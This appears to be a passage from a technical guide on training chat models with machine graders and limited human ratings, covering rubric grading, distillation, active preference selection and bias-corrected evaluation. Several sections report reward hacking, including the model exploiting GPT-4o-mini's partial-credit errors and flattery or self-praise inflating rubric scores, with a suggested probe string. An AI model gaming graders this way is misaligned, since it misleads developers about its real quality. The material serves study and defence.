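Both graders made similar kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, and when it covered the right topic without making the required point. To reduce the first kind of mistake, a criterion such as "lists the tenancy agreement and the bank statement" should be split in two, so that the grader can't give full credit for one document.

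Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, and compared the probability it gave each answer with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi(y|x, C)\right]$$

Here $C$ is the rubric, and the average is per token. $\Delta$ starts below zero and rises as the model learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did, while the training grader's score rose until the end or nearly the end. A team that can't afford frontier graders could stop training when $\Delta$ stops rising, although four runs are too few to rely on this completely.

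A strong grader doesn't correct a poor rubric. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, strong judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics had only positive weights, so they rewarded extra content and didn't directly penalise errors. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has about a 40% chance of containing a mistake, and one with 20 has about a 64% chance. Rubrics with penalties might have done better.

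*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the tricks that work on rubric graders. It presents a testbed in which researchers give the grader a known bias and watch how the model learns to exploit it. A small team can try a simpler version before training by adding "This is a complete and accurate answer" to a few bad answers and checking whether their scores rise.

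### Letting the model grade itself

The cheapest option is to have the model in training grade its own answers. Constitutional AI relied on this for its first stage, but Kongsilp's shopping model lost most of its early gains when it judged its own attempts. If a model treats an invented law as real when writing an answer, it will probably do the same when grading it.

Self-grading makes more sense when the grading copy has information that the answering copy lacked. On-policy self-distillation works much like Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for complaints, except that the model rereads the question with a correct solution or a hint instead of a user's follow-up. Lambert describes how Cursor used a version of this for its coding model Composer 2.5, inserting hints where a judging model found a bug from a list of common ones. *PaperGym* first uses a rubric as the extra information, then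 uses rubric rewards. It warns that rubric information can leak into the answers, so the model might learn to refer to things it will not have in real use.

A stronger model can do the same job. In on-policy distillation, the university's model writes an answer and a teacher model gives a probability to each of its tokens. The token's advantage is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(a_t|s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

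where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it. If the student begins to name an invented law with a token it gave a probability of 0.2, and the teacher gives that token 0.01, the advantage is about −3. The student gets detailed feedback on its own mistakes without a single user, and Lambert lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5 among recent models trained with new forms of distillation. The university would need a teacher whose token probabilities it can see, and usually one that divides text into the same tokens. It would also have to accept the teacher's mistakes.

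Graders often explain their verdicts, and developers usually discard the explanation and keep the score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both become 0.8. They put the critique $c$ in front of the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that received it. The model then learns

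$$\pi(y|x,c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,P(c|x,y)$$

which gives more probability to answers likely to earn that critique. In use, the developers supply a favourable critique, such as "correct, efficient and compact", and the model writes an answer to match. This is the reading of feedback that would have spoiled Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, where a complaint about length would have led to longer answers. It does no harm here because the developers choose the critique. Luo and colleagues report that the method matched or beat training on scores in pilot experiments. It could suit a team with only a few hundred written comments, though the researchers haven't shown that it works with so few.

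### What a grader passes on

The experiment with headings suggests that even a slight preference in the training pairs can have a large effect. The most common such preference is for longer answers. In *Olmo 3's* unfiltered data, a fifth of the preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones by more than about 540 tokens, roughly a page. This was true of both GPT-judged pairs and delta-learning pairs, because larger models write more. The developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. Some test scores fell, especially in mathematics, but staff who tried the models almost always preferred the shorter answers, and the model that gave them did better after reinforcement learning.

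Graders can also favour their own writing. Lambert cites research that found this bias in language models, and Malik and colleagues saw a slight version of it in reward models. A university whose model learned from Qwen's answers should therefore avoid using Qwen as its only grader. Mahmoud and colleagues chose models from three companies for their panel, partly to reduce this bias.

Models also pick up habits from the answers they are trained on. The Olmo developers removed examples that named another company's model, which could have led Olmo to identify itself as that company's product, and examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values. Such filters catch what developers think to look for. A grader's preferences about how to discuss religion or family are harder to find because they show up only as a tendency across thousands of verdicts.

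A general grader is also likely to be weakest on the subjects where a small team most needs help. Lambert thinks few teams need to train their own judge, because leading models are already trained extensively for the task, but he makes an exception for work that depends on private information. The university's rules and deadlines are information of this kind, and a grader that hasn't been given them can only reward answers that sound right. Before training a special judge, the university could put the relevant rule in the grader's prompt, as the Olmo developers did with reference answers for some of their chat prompts. This wouldn't work for a national-language team, because a short note can't teach a grader to recognise an unnatural phrase. The team needs native speakers to check the grader's verdicts before relying on them.

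### Whether machine judgments match people's

Claims that models judge as well as people are often based on different comparisons. The next table lists some of these comparisons alongside the agreement between InstructGPT's labellers. The last row uses macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights criteria that answers meet and criteria they don't equally.

| Judge | Task | Compared with | Agreement |
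|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's labellers | Choosing between answers | Each other | About 73% |
| GPT-4 | Choosing between answers | Human annotators | About 65% |
| Rule that the larger model wins | Choosing between answers | GPT-4o | 80.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Marking medical criteria | Three frontier models | 92.1% |
| Each of those three models | Marking medical and science criteria | Human graders | 79.4–81.3 (macro-F1) |

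The highest figures come from comparing machines with machines. Geng and colleagues cite the 65% for GPT-4 from a 2023 study, and newer models may do better. The last row is the best evidence for machine grading because it involves people and, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, falls within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tests. But it concerns specific criteria that somebody had already written down, and it is easier to agree on whether an answer mentions a side effect than on which of two answers a worried patient would rather read.

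Agreement before training is also a poor predictor of agreement afterwards. GPT-4o-mini started at 83% agreement in medicine, but the model being trained still learned to exploit the other 17%.

The alternative is to train on machine judgments and test whether the model improves. Geng and colleagues used mostly tests whose answers a program can check, so their gains in mathematics and knowledge don't depend on a judge's preferences. But those gains don't show that people would enjoy talking to the model. AlpacaEval comes closer to measuring that, but its judge is a model, and a model trained on one grader's preferences may score well with another grader that shares them. For example, Suh and colleagues' simplest simulator improved an automatic score but not people's judgments.

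Wang and colleagues' WorldPM study is more useful here because it tested reward models on people's choices. It found that 100,000 machine-rated pairs worked about as well as 7,000 pairs from trained annotators. At 4 cents a pair, the machine-rated set would cost $4,000, while the human set would cost nearly $19,000 even with one rater per pair. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a team with $5,000 and no users should start with a model grader.

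Lambert gives the same advice to beginners and expects larger projects to add human judgments later. Early studies, relying mostly on chat tests, presented machine feedback as a complete replacement for human feedback. Later work on a wider range of tasks got better results by sending the difficult cases to people and the rest to models. Leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, though they publish too little about it for outsiders to know how much it adds.

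## Making a small number of human ratings go further

A team that starts with a model grader and adds human ratings later must choose which answers to show people. Two random answers to the same prompt are often so similar that a person's choice between them is of little use.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

One way to find more useful pairs is to train an ensemble, a group of small reward models that start from different random weights. Their scores converge where the ratings collected so far settle the matter and differ where they don't. If member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ gives answer A a probability $p_m$ of beating answer B, and $\bar p$ is the average, the disagreement is

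$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

A method called infomax asks for ratings of the pair of responses on which the members of an ensemble disagree most. Disagreement is the variance of the members' estimates of the probability that people will prefer the first response. When five of ten members put the probability at 0.9 and five at 0.1, the variance is 0.16. When all ten put it at 0.5, the variance is zero. The ensemble then predicts that people will split evenly, and one more vote would improve its predictions little.

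Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared infomax with several other methods in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). For each prompt, a small Gemini model wrote 100 answers, and the method under test picked two to be rated. The best method was double Thompson sampling, which draws one ensemble member at random and takes its highest-scoring answer, then draws again until it gets a different answer. Both answers therefore have some chance of being the best. Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 ratings to reach the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000. Infomax did well early on but later fell behind, possibly because it kept picking answers already known to be poor.

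In the experiment, a larger reward model trained on human preferences made the choices instead of people, with some randomness. The researchers also left the chat model unchanged and used the newly trained reward model only to pick the best of 100 answers.

A follow-up paper, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), also trained the chat model. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and infomax selected two for comparison. With fewer than 20,000 preference judgments, the model did as well as one trained by ordinary RLHF on 200,000. Part of the reduction came from updating both the reward model and the chat model after every 64 judgments, which kept the data on-policy. A simulator again replaced human raters, and it also judged the final models.

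Asghari and colleagues also predict a thousandfold saving, with a million choices matching a billion under ordinary RLHF. That prediction extends a curve for ordinary RLHF 5,000 times beyond the largest amount of data they tested, so it isn't a sound basis for a budget. Even the tenfold saving would be hard for a small team to copy, because collecting 20,000 choices in groups of 64 takes more than 300 rounds, and a vendor that delivers weekly for six weeks allows only six.

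The saving might be smaller still with real raters. Unlike a simulator, people take longer over difficult pairs, and they may also judge them less consistently. If accuracy falls from 72% on random pairs to 60% on selected ones, the $(2q-1)^2$ rule implies that each rating loses about four-fifths of its value. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent gains over earlier selection methods on existing preference datasets, which is closer to real use. But those labels had already been collected, so the results don't measure how long people would spend on the selected pairs.

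### When random pairs do as well

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested whether these methods produce good training data for DPO as well as for reward models. They took answers from 30 open models and had a language model judge the selected pairs. The table gives gains in percentage points over an early version of Tülu 3 8B. The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points in the third column and below 2 points in the fourth as noise.

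| Selection method | Answers judged per prompt | Gain after DPO, average of four tests | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| One member's best answer, another's worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

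For DPO, infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than choosing pairs at random. Double Thompson sampling tends to pair two strong answers, which leaves DPO little difference to learn from. The two methods designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality did far better, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs worked better than training on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full set of unselected ones.

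This is less useful for saving human ratings than it looks. If the ensemble already predicts a large gap, a person will usually confirm it, so the rating adds little information. The last row supports this, since delta learning matched the best methods on DPO without any judgments, but it did badly for reward models and for two alternatives to DPO. A team could let a machine label the obvious pairs and keep its human ratings for the uncertain ones.

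*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no significant advantage from selection over random choice in online DPO, where the model being trained writes all the answers. The selection method favoured prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large predicted gap, and took about 20 times as long per round as random choice. The result likely differs from that of Melikidze and colleagues because thirty models of different sizes produce some very good and some very bad answers, while one model's answers to a prompt tend to be of similar quality.

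Selection did help in harmlessness training with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where random pairs sometimes led to a large loss of general ability and selected pairs didn't. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and used machine judges. A small team should probably begin with random pairs, remove near-identical answers, and try an ensemble only if it is training a reward model that it can update often.

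### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

Developers can also have a model grader label every pair, then ask people to check the labels most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) finds these labels by training a reward model on the grader's labels and using it to score the same pairs. A reward model learns the general pattern in its data, so if it scores the rejected response much higher than the preferred one, the label is probably wrong. People check those pairs, and developers train the next reward model on them and on the pairs where the first model's scores clearly match the label.

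Suppose the grader labels 10,000 pairs for the university and gets 80% right. If people check 1,000 at random and always label correctly, they will fix about 200 errors and raise accuracy to 82%. If they instead check the 1,000 most doubtful pairs and half are mislabelled, they will fix 500 errors and raise accuracy to 85%. The new reward model may then correct similar errors elsewhere.

This method can't find errors the grader makes consistently. If the grader always prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn the same preference, and none of those labels will look doubtful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a router that could help, a language model that assigns each question to an AI or a person before either answers. It chooses the AI by default, because the AI beats untrained raters on most of the benchmark's questions. It chooses a person when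 the question matches a written description of cases where people with internet access clearly do better, so a question can go to a person even when the grader is confident. The university could write such a description after reading a few hundred of its grader's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork measured how well different mixtures of people and models matched carefully checked human labels.

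| Who labelled the pairs | Objective tasks | Subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with adaptively retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The mixtures did best, and their lead was wider on tasks where a language model with tools could check facts. On subjective tasks, guided models barely outperformed people until the researchers added the retrieved examples. The researchers also took part in later rounds of annotation, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared understanding of the task that a new team wouldn't have.

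*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a routing system, already in commercial use, that labels products for an online shop. It chooses between a quick answer from a language model, a slower answer with reasoning, and human review. The shop limits how much people review, and the reviewed cases become examples for improving the prompts, training data and rules. The system suits a new service because it doesn't need a large test set to start. However, the study treats every human label as correct, which is safer when people apply a product rule than when they choose between two pieces of advice.

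A team that sends only doubtful cases to people won't know how good the remaining labels are. In the example above, nobody has checked the other 9,000 labels, and 1,500 of them are wrong. People should also check a random sample of the unflagged labels. If they checked 200 and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1.5%.

### Correcting a biased grader

A random sample of human ratings can also correct a grader's average score. Suppose the university wants to know how often people prefer its new model to the old one. The grader compares the two on 20,000 prompts, and the new model wins 60% of the time. On another 500 prompts, both the grader and a person choose between the two models. The person picks the new model 52% of the time and the grader 61%, so the grader's figure is 9 points too high. Subtracting those 9 points from 60% gives an estimate of 51%.

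Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If $h_j$ is the human verdict on one of the $n$ shared prompts, $f_j$ is the grader's verdict on it, and $f_i$ is a verdict on one of the $N$ others, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j)$$

However biased the grader is, the estimate is right on average, because the second term removes the bias. It can still be imprecise. If the grader's errors are mostly random, the difference between its verdicts and people's will vary so much that the university would do better to ignore the grader. A weight $\lambda$ solves this:

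$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average human verdict, $\bar f_n$ is the grader's average on the same prompts, and $\bar f_N$ is its average on the others. In the example, the grader scored the shared prompts one point higher than the rest, which suggests that they happened to favour the new model slightly. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, the estimate moves from 52% to 51.4%. The best weight is

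$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(h,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

With this weight and unlimited machine verdicts, the variance of the estimate falls to $1-\rho^2$ times its value with human ratings alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the variance falls to 64%, so 500 human ratings give the same precision as 500/0.64, or about 780, would without machine verdicts. The margin of error shrinks from 4.4 points to 3.5.

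When two models are about equally good and the grader errs equally in both directions, $\rho$ is twice the rate of agreement minus one.

| Grader's agreement with people | Correlation $\rho$ | Value of 500 human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 549 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 634 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 781 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1,389 |

Disagreement between people also limits the gain. If two people who judge the same pair agree 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's labellers did, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 2 × 0.73 − 1, or 0.46, when the models are evenly matched. Even a grader that predicted exactly what share of people would prefer each answer could then make 500 ratings worth only about 925. The last row of the table is possible only if people agree at least 82% of the time.

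*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the grader's two error rates into the estimate. Suppose a grader approves 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it approves 65% of all answers, then 60% of the answers must be good, since 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.65. The university would still need human labels to learn the two rates, which could differ between housing and coursework.

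### Why a grader often can't double the value of ratings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate when verdicts are yes or no and people rate a random sample. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the grader agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. Under those conditions, machine verdicts can at most double the effective number of human ratings.

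A grader can agree with people often and still be uninformative. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are good. A grader that approves every answer agrees with people 90% of the time but provides no information. The most informative grader with the same agreement rejects all ten bad answers but also ten good ones. Its $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so each human rating is as informative as 1.8 ratings would be without the grader.

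Without correction, a grader can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer a set of true-or-false questions, and each gets right every question that the grader does, plus some that the grader gets wrong. The grader marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this when Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, graded ten leading models on that exam and ranked them badly out of order.

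The gain can exceed a factor of two when two models are closely matched. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the new model wins about half the time and any useful grader agrees with people more often than that. A correlation with human ratings above 0.71, or agreement above about 85%, would then more than double the effective number of ratings. Dorner and colleagues never saw a gain this large on MT-Bench, where they used GPT-4 in place of experts to compare pairs of answers. The effective number of ratings nearly doubled for some models and rose much less for others. Earlier studies of the method rarely found an increase of more than 50%.

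The limit also loosens when the grader is better at the task than the model it grades. If the grader makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, with $\varepsilon \le 1$, it can multiply the value of the ratings by at most $2/\varepsilon$. For example, if the model gets 20% of questions wrong and the grader gets 5% wrong, the limit is eight. This is encouraging for less-used models, since many are weaker than the best graders a team can rent. On MMLU, the gain exceeded a factor of two when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The same could happen where checking an answer is much easier than writing it, or where a team has enough data to train a specialized grader. For matters of taste, though, the limit still depends on how much people disagree.

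Having the grader report a probability instead of a yes or no helps a little. Dividing the prompts into groups and correcting each group separately can help too, but it rarely more than doubled the value of human ratings for leading models.

The correction also depends on how the prompts for human rating were chosen. If the 500 prompts were those on which an ensemble disagreed most, the grader would probably make more mistakes on them than on the rest, and the correction would be wrong. Newer versions of the method account for this kind of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), for example, ranks models when earlier votes determine which two to compare next. A small team can avoid the problem by keeping a separate random sample of prompts for measurement.

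### A corrected average doesn't make a better reward

These guarantees apply to measuring a model, not to training it. The university can find that its grader scores answers 9 points too high on average and still not know which answers it overrated. Subtracting 9 points from every reward wouldn't affect GRPO, which already subtracts the group's average, or DPO, which uses only the order of the answers in each pair.

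Training can also make an old correction wrong, because the model may learn to exploit the grader, as Mahmoud and colleagues' model did with GPT-4o-mini. The university therefore needs a new sample of human ratings for each version it wants to measure. It should keep those ratings out of training until it has finished the comparison, because training on them would make the model look better than it is.

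### A worked budget

The following example plan is for a small company with a working chat model, 2,000 weekly users and $50,000 to spend over 12 weeks. The prices for annotators and specialists are nearly double the earlier wage-based estimates for a usable rating, to allow for a vendor's costs. The price for machine judgments matches that of *JudgeLM* (2023), which spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments. Newer graders may be cheaper.

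| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Messages per user per week | 10, or 20,000 in total |
| Users who let the company reuse their messages | Half |
| Messages that lead to a vote between two answers | 1%, or 200 votes a week |
| One annotator's rating of a pair | $5 |
| One specialist's rating of a pair | $50 |
| One machine verdict | $0.04 |
| Grader's agreement with annotators | 80% |

The company collects 50,000 user messages over five weeks and has its model write two answers to each. A grader compares each pair in both orders, and the company trains a new version of the model on the verdicts. Annotators then check the most doubtful pairs, and the company trains a second version on the corrected set.

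| Spending | Cost |
|---|---|
| Machine verdicts on 50,000 training pairs | $4,000 |
| Annotators' ratings of the 3,000 most doubtful pairs | $15,000 |
| Annotators' ratings of 500 other pairs, picked at random | $2,500 |
| 160 specialists' ratings on high-stakes subjects | $8,000 |
| Two tests, each with 1,000 human ratings and machine verdicts on 10,000 pairs | $11,600 |
| Computing (assumed) | $5,000 |
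| Reserve | $3,900 |
| Total | $50,000 |

The first test compares the machine-trained version with the original model, and the second compares the corrected version with the machine-trained one. In each test, adding machine verdicts makes the result from 1,000 human ratings as precise as one from about 1,480, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The machine verdicts cost $800, while another 480 human ratings would cost $2,400. The second test matters most for the next budget because it shows whether the $15,000 spent on doubtful pairs improved the model. It can reliably detect a win rate of about 54% or more.

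Those corrections would improve the labels only modestly. At 80% agreement, the grader mislabels about 10,000 of the 50,000 pairs. If half of the 3,000 doubtful pairs are mislabeled, annotators fix 1,500 errors and raise the share of correct labels from 80% to 83%. A larger gain would require a reward model that learns from the corrections and relabels similar pairs.

Users' votes are free, while 2,400 votes from annotators would cost $12,000. The company can use about 2,000 user votes from the first ten weeks to check whether the grader agrees with the people who asked the questions as well as it agrees with annotators. In the last two weeks, it can have users compare the final version with the original, where about 400 votes would give a margin of error of at least 5 points.

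The plan depends most on the assumption that the machine verdicts agree with human ratings 80% of the time. At 65%, the machine verdicts in each test would add the equivalent of only 88 human ratings, worth $440, and would cost more than they saved. The company could first spend $1,000 of its reserve on 200 human ratings to measure the agreement to within about 6 points.
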